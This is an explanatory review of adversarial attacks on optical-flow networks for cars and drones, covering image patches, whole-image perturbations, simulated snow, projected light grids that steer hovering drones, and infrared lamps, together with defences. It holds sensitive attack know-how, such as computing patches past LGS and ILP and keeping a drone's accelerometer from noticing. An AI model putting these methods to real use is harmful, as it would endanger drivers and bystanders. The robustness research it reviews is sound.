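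Anand and colleagues proposed ILP in 2020 for software that recognizes actions in video. It uses second derivatives, which measure how abruptly the gradient changes. A steady fade from dark to light has a gradient, but its second derivative is zero, so ILP responds mainly to sharp edges and fine texture. It then checks the marked pixels one by one and fills the suspicious ones with colours from their surroundings.

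LGS worked well for classification. A patch covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. Naseer and colleagues also reported that LGS resisted attackers who knew about it, but other researchers broke it in 2020.

### Accuracy with and without a patch

Both defences also remove some of the strong edges of lane markings, number plates and leaves, which are common in street scenes. A classifier can still recognize the main object without these details, but a flow network needs them to match every small region with the next image.

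The table gives the average endpoint error on KITTI in pixels. The patches were 100 pixels wide and stayed in the same place in both images. "Aware" means the researchers computed the patch against the defence in use. GMA is a version of RAFT that also gathers motion information from across the image, and FlowFormer is based on a transformer.

| Network | No defence, no patch | LGS, no patch | ILP, no patch | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, aware patch | ILP, aware patch |
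|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 | 84.48 | 34.41 | 65.02 |
| Repaired FlowNetC | 11.10 | 13.13 | 12.77 | 12.64 | 11.68 | 12.31 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 | 25.11 | 25.28 | 25.29 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 | 15.27 | 15.43 | 15.65 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

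When no patch was present, the defences added between 0.7 and 2.0 pixels of error. This hardly matters for SpyNet, but it more than doubled the error of the three most accurate networks. RAFT's error was lower with a patch and no defence (0.80 pixels) than with a defence and no patch (at least 1.36 pixels). Since a car will rarely encounter a patch, fitting either defence to RAFT would do more harm than good.

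The test may overstate the harm for two reasons. RAFT's error of 0.63 is about a ninth of what Schrodi and colleagues measured on KITTI, probably because this version had been trained on KITTI images. On unfamiliar streets its normal error would be higher, so the same added error would be a smaller percentage increase. The researchers also tuned the defences for FlowNetC, and gentler settings might have done less harm to the other networks.

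### Computing a patch through the defence

Scheurer and colleagues report how much a patch changed the flow outside its own area when the attacker didn't know about the defences. On FlowNetC, the change was 73.7 pixels without a defence, 3.8 with LGS and 4.7 with ILP, so both defences removed most of the patch's effect.

An attacker trying to get past a defence needs to know how each small change to the patch affects the flow. LGS and ILP make this difficult because they contain thresholds. A small change usually leaves a value on the same side of a threshold, so it appears to have no effect, and the gradients that guide the search for a better patch disappear.

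The attack solves this by running the defence normally in the forward direction, but treating the troublesome steps as if they passed their input on unchanged when it computes gradients. This approximation is accurate enough to improve the patch. The search minimizes

L = S + α‖∇P‖

where S is the average cosine between the flow with and without the patch, the same measure that Ranjan and colleagues used. The second term measures the gradients in the patch P, and α sets how much they count. For ILP, it uses second derivatives instead. A patch with weak gradients stays below the threshold, so the defence leaves it in the image.

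On FlowNetC, these smoother patches changed the flow by 23.4 pixels despite LGS and by 55.3 pixels despite ILP. Patches computed against one defence often worked against the other, so an attacker may not need to know which of the two a car uses.

### When a patch makes the flow more accurate

The search produced noisy patches for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, even though noise has the strong gradients that the defence targets. The last two columns of the table are also odd, because the defended versions of these networks were more accurate with a patch than without one.

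The rescaling step can explain both results. Suppose the strongest gradient in a street image is 100, and the gradients around a car's outline average 30. After rescaling, the outline has a value of 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.15, so the defence damages it. Adding a patch with gradients of 250 lowers the outline's value to 30/250 = 0.12, which is below the threshold, so the defence removes the patch and leaves the outline intact.

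Scheurer and colleagues tested the idea that the patch attracts the damage to itself by using a plain checkerboard instead of a computed pattern. This reduced RAFT's error from 1.42 to 0.92 pixels with LGS and from 1.36 to 0.70 pixels with ILP.

This complicates one of their main conclusions, that the defences make accurate networks less robust. They measured robustness as the change in a defended network's output when a patch appears. With LGS, a patch changed RAFT's output by about 1.5 pixels, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary patch without the defence, but much of the 1.5-pixel change was an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the defences could be effective if they did not damage clean images.

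The low errors with ILP may also overstate its robustness. The search favoured patches that changed the predicted flow, even if the change made it more accurate. An attacker who maximized the distance from the true motion might cause larger errors.

Results on other datasets were mixed. The supplement to *Detection Defenses* reports that ILP made the three accurate networks more robust on some computer-generated scenes. Both defences did the most harm on camera recordings and highly detailed images, which are closest to what a car's camera records. *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* proposes looking for patches in the network's internal features. A detector like this could leave the image untouched unless it found an attack.

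### Small changes to every pixel

LGS and ILP look for an attack concentrated in one area. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) instead spread the changes over both images in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*. Their attack, PCFA, tries to make the network report that nothing is moving, while keeping the changes within

√(Σδ² / 2IC) ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to one colour value, I is the number of pixels per image and C is the number of colour channels. The formula includes a factor of two because the attack changes two images. An ε of 0.005 allows an average change of 0.5% of the colour range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. Individual pixels may change more if others change less.

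At that setting, PCFA reduced the average motion that RAFT estimated on KITTI from 32.4 to 3.5 pixels. With changes of 5%, the estimated motion almost disappeared.

Of the five networks tested, RAFT and GMA were the most accurate but also the least robust. SpyNet was the most robust and the least accurate, with FlowNet2 and PWC-Net in between. Accurate networks rely on fine detail, which PCFA can alter without much visible change. Robustness alone does not make a network useful, since one that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust.

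Schmalfuss and colleagues designed PCFA to measure the worst case. A roadside attacker could not use it, or the whole-image attack by Schrodi and colleagues. PCFA also works far better when the attacker computes new changes for every pair of images. When Schmalfuss and colleagues computed one set of changes for all KITTI images, RAFT still estimated about 28.5 pixels of motion.

### Adversarial snow and rain

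In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) used simulated weather instead of arbitrary pixel changes. They placed 3,000 snowflakes in a three-dimensional scene and gave each one a position and a direction of fall. The software computes where each flake appears in both images, accounts for the camera's movement, and hides flakes that are behind objects.

This attack is considerably more restricted than one that can edit pixels freely, because each snowflake's movement in the image must match its distance from the camera. Suppose a flake falls 5 cm between two images and the camera's focal length is 720 pixels. At a distance of 2 m the flake moves 720 × 0.05/2 = 18 pixels in the image, and at 20 m it moves 1.8.

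The attack can adjust each flake's position, colour and transparency. Like PCFA, it pushes the estimated motion towards zero, but it adds a penalty proportional to δ²/d for each flake, where δ is how far the attack moves the flake and d is its distance from the camera. Distant flakes can therefore move further for the same penalty, since the same shift is less visible in the image.

The table shows how much each attack changed the estimated flow on Sintel, in pixels. The random snow has as many flakes as the adversarial snow but isn't optimized.

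| Network | Random snow | Adversarial snow | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| Repaired FlowNetC | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

FlowFormer's flow estimates changed the most under PCFA and the least under adversarial snow, so a network's robustness depends heavily on the type of attack. The repair that protects FlowNetC from patches did little against snow.

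Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that accurate networks resist adversarial weather better. They explain that these networks detect individual flakes and keep the error close to them, while less accurate ones spread it over the surrounding area. The table supports this only partly, because the flow estimates of the much less accurate SpyNet changed slightly less than RAFT's under adversarial snow. The measure also counts a correct estimate of a falling flake's motion as a change.

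Ordinary weather accounts for much of the damage. Random snow caused 71% as much change as adversarial snow in FlowNet2, but only about half as much in RAFT.

Training on random snow made RAFT less vulnerable to adversarial snow and rain. When half of the training images from one version of Sintel contained snow, the change that adversarial snow caused in RAFT's flow estimates fell from 9.9 to 3.8 pixels. For adversarial rain it fell from 8.0 to 6.0, even though the training images contained no rain. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly. Adding snow to all of the images from that version gave a little more protection but made RAFT less accurate on some tests.

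The researchers say that nobody can manipulate real weather in this way. Computing the snow for Sintel's test images can also take days on a data-centre graphics card. The attack is a way to search for unusually bad snowfall that could still occur by chance.

### Averaging over shifted images

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that requires no training and no attack detection. It makes copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, and computes the network's internal features for every copy. It then shifts the features back to realign them and averages them. Shifts of up to d pixels in each direction produce (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3.

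Features of real objects should line up again after the shift is reversed. The disturbance from an attack depends more on the exact position of each pixel, so it differs between copies and partly cancels out. If the disturbances in N copies were unrelated, averaging would reduce their typical size to 1/√N, or one seventh for 49 copies. If they have a correlation of ρ, the reduction is only to

√((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N)

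The researchers measured correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in an image classifier. At a correlation of 0.3, using 49 copies would reduce the disturbance only to 56% of its original size.

For optical flow, the defence was applied to the part of RAFT that computes image features. The attacks changed the first image of each pair, taken from the DAVIS video dataset, by up to 4% of the brightness range. The defence recovered at most 29.2% of the lost accuracy, so if an attack added 10 pixels of error, about 7 would remain at best. Averaging the final flow estimates instead of the features worked less well. The defence recovered 7.5% of the accuracy lost to simulated snow and 3.7% of that lost to rain.

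The researchers give no running time for optical flow. In an image classifier, using 49 copies increased the time from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds and the memory from 158 to 650 megabytes. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 1 m in the extra 0.063 seconds. A flow network would probably need more time and memory, because a car's camera images are larger than the test images.

Lao and colleagues did not test the defence on optical flow against an attacker who knew about it. They ran that test only on image classification, where the defence raised accuracy under attack from 46.4% to 55.2% and an informed attacker reduced it to 52.4%. They argue that informed attacks are impractical because computing one for a single small image took 10.6 gigabytes of memory. This argument is weak because many consumer graphics cards have more memory than that.

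They also did not test the defence against patches. Moving the whole image by a few pixels leaves a patch's pattern intact, so the network would probably compute similar misleading features from every shifted copy. The defence is therefore better suited to attacks like PCFA than to patches, such as a sticker on a van.

### How newer flow networks compare

Most of the networks in these studies date from 2022 or earlier. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer one, SEA-RAFT. This benchmark applies 20 kinds of image corruption, including blur, noise, compression and weather, to detailed computer-generated scenes, but it does not include attacks. The table gives the error on clean images and how much corruption changed the estimated flow, both in pixels.

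| Network | Error on clean images | Average change, all 20 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.49 | 8.54 | 16.73 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 5.70 | 4.69 | 19.99 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 6.56 | 7.92 | 11.13 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 2.81 | 5.30 | 33.00 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 4.70 | 3.60 | 8.60 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.33 | 39.79 | 63.71 |
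| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 7.43 | 7.16 | 42.41 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.79 | 39.73 | 40.18 |
| SpyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.22 | 12.08 | 18.20 |

SEA-RAFT was the most accurate network and, on average, the least affected by corruption. It also resisted noise almost as well as FlowNet2, so a network can be accurate without being as sensitive to small random changes as RAFT is. Oei and colleagues suggest that SEA-RAFT and FlowNet2 both benefit from refining their estimates in stages.

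The averages depend heavily on the weather tests. Rain alone accounts for 38% of RAFT's average change, and GMFlow performed much better than SEA-RAFT in both snow and rain. A carmaker would therefore learn more from the individual tests than from the overall ranking.

The ranking also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. The patch, PCFA and adversarial-snow studies did not test SEA-RAFT or GMFlow. Optimized snow changed RAFT's flow estimates twice as much as random snow did, so an attacker could probably disturb these newer networks more than ordinary corruption does.

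## Light attacks on optical flow: drones in 2016 and infrared lamps in 2026

Unlike a printed patch, projected light and lamps can change from one frame to the next, so an attacker can use them to create false motion or hide real motion. In 2016, researchers steered hovering drones by moving light across the ground. In 2026, another team used flickering infrared lamps to disguise an object's motion from two optical-flow networks, though only on a small laboratory track.

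### Why a hovering drone follows a moving light

Many small drones stay in one place by using a downward-facing camera and software that compares successive images of the ground. If the ground seems to have shifted, the software treats this as drift and steers the drone back. Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, used this correction to control drones from outside.

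The software first looks for corners, which are points where brightness changes sharply in two directions. A corner avoids the aperture problem because it reveals movement along both axes. The Lucas-Kanade method then combines the brightness equations of all the pixels in a small window around each corner. It chooses the single movement (Δx, Δy) that minimizes

Σ(∂I/∂x · Δx + ∂I/∂y · Δy + ∂I/∂t)²

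The technique is still in use. *Quadcopter Position Hold Function using Optical Flow in a Smartphone-based Flight Computer* (Caliston, Aliac and Nogra, 2025) combines the same corner detector with Lucas-Kanade to keep a drone in position.

The weak point is the assumption that everything on the ground is stationary. Suppose a drone hovers at a height of 2 m, its camera has a focal length of 300 pixels, and an attacker projects a grid of bright dots onto the ground. If the attacker moves the grid 20 cm to the right, the dots move 300 × 0.2/2 = 30 pixels to the right in the image. Dots painted on the ground would move like this only if the drone had drifted 20 cm to the left, so the controller moves the drone 20 cm to the right. The dots are then back where they started in the image and the drone stops, but if the attacker keeps moving the grid, the drone keeps following it.

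The camera still records the real ground as well. Brighente, in *Drones Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, explains that the software averages the movement of all the corners, so the attacker needs to create many of them. If a share q of the corners is false and the light moves at speed w, a drone moving at speed v measures an average movement of

q(w − v) + (1 − q)(−v) = qw − v

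The controller brings this to zero, so v = qw. If 40% of the corners are false, the drone follows at 40% of the light's speed. Over bare concrete, where the camera finds few real corners, the drone would move at almost the light's speed.

Davidson and colleagues first measured in simulation how well an attacker could mislead the Lucas-Kanade method. They then showed that the attack worked on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter. Unlike most of the flow attacks described so far, this one moved a real vehicle. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes how they projected laser grids onto ground surfaces with different textures. It gives the attack distance as 4 to 10 feet (1.2 to 3 m), so the attacker has to be close to the drone or to the ground below it.

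### Outvoting the false corners

Davidson and colleagues proposed replacing the average with RANSAC (random sample consensus), a method that ignores measurements inconsistent with the rest. It picks a few corners at random, computes a movement from them, and counts how many other corners match it. After many repetitions, it keeps the movement that matches the most corners. Davidson and colleagues also proposed a version that gives some measurements more weight, which they describe as more robust.

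In the example with 40% false corners, the real corners all show that the ground is still, so RANSAC should keep the drone in place. If 60% are false, RANSAC uses those instead and the drone moves at the full speed of the light, whereas averaging would have limited it to 60% of that speed. RANSAC therefore protects well against a few projected dots, but over plain ground, where there are few real corners, it can be worse than averaging.

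Traffic can cause a similar failure without an attacker. In *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization*, Fonod and Geroliminis (2026) aligned video from drones hovering over busy intersections in Songdo, South Korea. When several vehicles moved off together, the software sometimes aligned the images to the vehicles instead of the road. With ORB, a fast method for finding and matching features, and settings meant for real-time use, this happened in 28 of 304 image pairs that contained such a group. In those 28 pairs, the median error at the image corners was 18.8 pixels, or about a metre on the ground.

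The 28 cases overstate the problem somewhat, because 22 came from a single location and 10 of the 11 pairs more than a second apart were general breakdowns of a kind that also occurred with no moving group in view. But the 17 pairs a second or less apart show a weakness in the voting. In one, only 23% of the points that supported the result lay on moving vehicles, yet the result followed 96% of the vehicles' movement. This is probably because the software could also stretch and tilt the image, which let it fit the vehicles and much of the road at once. A drone that estimates only a sideways shift should be harder to mislead with a minority of points.

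Counting supporting points also could not identify the wrong estimates, because those that followed the vehicles had about as many as the correct ones. Ignoring all points on vehicles solved the problem for every method tested, but this requires a detector that recognizes vehicles. A drone would need some other way to recognize projected dots.

An accelerometer could help, because a drone that follows the light accelerates while its optical flow indicates that it is hovering. But a patient attacker could keep this difference small. Accelerating the light to 0.5 m/s over ten seconds requires only 0.05 m/s², about the error from misjudging the drone's tilt by 0.3 degrees. Satellite positioning would reveal a long drift outdoors, but it often doesn't work indoors.

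### Infrared lamps on a moving object

Light can also hide motion by breaking brightness constancy. In the earlier example of the brightness equation, brightness fell by 20 levels between frames, which meant the object had moved two pixels to the right. If a lamp on the object adds 20 levels in the second frame, the fall disappears and the equation gives no movement. If it adds 40, the object seems to move two pixels to the left.

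Modern networks compare learned features instead of solving this equation, so an attacker can't calculate the right brightness as easily. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You et al., July 2026) found suitable lamp settings by trial and error. The researchers attached nine infrared lamps to a plastic plate, moved it along a track in a dark box with adjustable lighting, and filmed it at 30 frames per second. They tested the attack on two networks, RAFT and PWC-Net.

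The attack has two stages. In the first, the track holds the plate still at each position while a genetic algorithm tries different brightness levels for the nine lamps. The camera photographs each combination, the network estimates the flow, and the algorithm combines and randomly alters the best settings to produce new ones. It needs only the network's output, not its gradients. Three terms decide which settings are best:

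- "Invisibility" rewards a blank flow field, in which nothing seems to move.
- "Imperceptibility" is meant to reward a flow field from which the true motion is hard to recover.
- The flash term rewards large changes in lamp brightness between frames.

This search is far too slow for a moving object, because the lamps have to change within the 33 milliseconds between frames. In the second stage, the researchers therefore use the settings they found to train a very small network that predicts the next lamp setting from the previous one.

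The small network receives no information about the object's position, the lighting or the camera image, so it cannot adapt its learned sequence of flashes if conditions change. The researchers did not compare it with lamps that simply switch on and off, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. Dropping the flash term weakened the attack on RAFT more than dropping either of the other two terms, which suggests that plain flicker may account for much of the attack's effect.

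### How much motion the lamps hid

You et al. tested RAFT with 5 to 15 refinement steps, or iterations. The table shows the invisibility score, where 1 means no visible motion. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the gap between the normal score and 1 that the attack closed.

| RAFT iterations | Score without attack | Score under attack | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
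| 5 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 35% |
| 9 | 0.813 | 0.935 | 65% |
| 12 | 0.820 | 0.919 | 55% |
| 15 | 0.814 | 0.912 | 53% |

At 12 iterations, the plate scored 0.820 with no attack and 0.919 with the lamps, where 1 would mean complete concealment. The lamps closed about half of the gap, a substantial effect but well short of making the motion disappear. The baseline is high probably because the score covers the whole image, most of which is stationary background. If an object fills a tenth of the image and everything else scores 1, the total can't fall below 0.9, however clearly the object's motion shows.

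The imperceptibility score, which rose from 0.924 to 0.982 at 12 iterations, seems to measure much the same thing as invisibility. The researchers interpret a high score as chaotic flow, but they define the score as one minus the average variance within small areas, so chaos should lower it and a blank field should raise it.

The other tests varied the plate's speed from 6 to 33 cm/s and the camera's distance from 30 to 120 cm. RAFT's invisibility score under attack fell from 0.929 at the lowest speed to 0.838 at the highest, and PWC-Net's fell from 0.932 to 0.842. You and colleagues conclude that the attack works better on slow objects. But slow objects produce less flow even without an attack, and the researchers don't report attack-free scores for each speed, so the attack itself may not have weakened as speed increased. The same problem affects the distance results, where RAFT's score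 stayed between 0.853 and 0.896.

The low speeds are a smaller obstacle than size and sunlight. A plate moving at 33 cm/s one metre from the camera crosses the image about as fast as a car travelling at 50 km/h crosses it from 42 m away. Nine lamps that light up a small plate would light very little of a car, and even in the box the attack became harder under the brightest lighting.

The researchers also tested the flashes in what they describe as the same environment used for training, with the plate on the same track. They did not show that the learned flashes would work on a real vehicle or with an unfamiliar camera. Timing could be another difficulty. If the lamps change 30 times a second and the camera records 60 frames a second, about half of all successive frame pairs will show the same lamp setting.

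The camera in these tests was stationary, which suits the uses the researchers describe, such as a car avoiding a traffic camera or a thief avoiding a security camera. When the camera is on a moving car, the road and buildings also move through the image. If the flow on the car ahead were blank, that car would seem to be keeping its distance, which would be dangerous if it were braking. But a detector could still find the car in each frame, and a lidar or radar could measure its distance.

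### Infrared filters

An infrared filter in front of the image sensor would block most of the light from these lamps. Petit and colleagues suggested one in 2015 after disturbing a driving camera with infrared lamps. According to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), light entering a typical colour camera passes through an infrared filter before it reaches the pixels, so You and colleagues' claim that most cameras have no such filter because they have to work in low light is too broad.

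The claim is more plausible for the sensor alone. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the image sensors typical in autonomous vehicles respond to wavelengths of 780 to 1,000 nanometres, which people cannot see. A camera without an infrared filter records this light as red, purple or magenta. The attack in *Invisible Reflections* used an infrared laser to make software misread traffic signs seen through such cameras. A car's vulnerability therefore depends on whether its cameras filter out infrared light.

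*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) warns that filters would significantly impair cameras at night and in low light. Removing the filter after dark would expose the camera to the lamps when there is the least daylight to compete with them.

A sensor that records infrared separately from red, green and blue might avoid this choice. Software could compute optical flow from the visible colours by day and use infrared at night. It could also compare the two, since an object that flickers only in infrared would be suspicious. You et al. tested no defence, so it is unknown how well either approach would work against their lamps.

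### Detecting laser light in camera images

In *Blinded by the Beam* (April 2026), Solanki, Amiri and colleagues presented a real-time defence against lasers aimed at vehicle cameras. They first simplified earlier laser attacks, which needed constant adjustment, by using fixed patterns of bright streaks or green circles. Even these made object recognition less accurate and interfered with camera-lidar fusion. Their detector combines image statistics with geometric features, because simple colour checks miss the subtler patterns. It detected attacks with over 90% accuracy on a compact computer.

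An earlier defence, *Laser Guard* (2025), filtered out about 70% to 75% of attacked images of street signs and 80% of attacked images of other objects. It took about 24 milliseconds to detect laser spots and 57 to detect beams, so at 30 frames per second the beam check could not finish before the next frame arrived.

An accuracy of 90% doesn't show how often a detector raises false alarms. At 30 frames per second, even a low error rate could produce them frequently. Software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but an attack on optical flow can do damage within a few frames.

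Solanki and colleagues tested their detector on object recognition and camera-lidar fusion, not optical flow. It might recognize the bright dots that misled the drones, since these also leave a visible pattern in each image. The infrared lamps are harder to detect because they mislead through the change between two frames, and each frame may look normal on its own. A detector for this attack would have to compare frames and look for surfaces that repeatedly brighten and darken while their outlines move steadily. It would also have to ignore indicators, emergency lights and reflections, which flicker in ordinary traffic.
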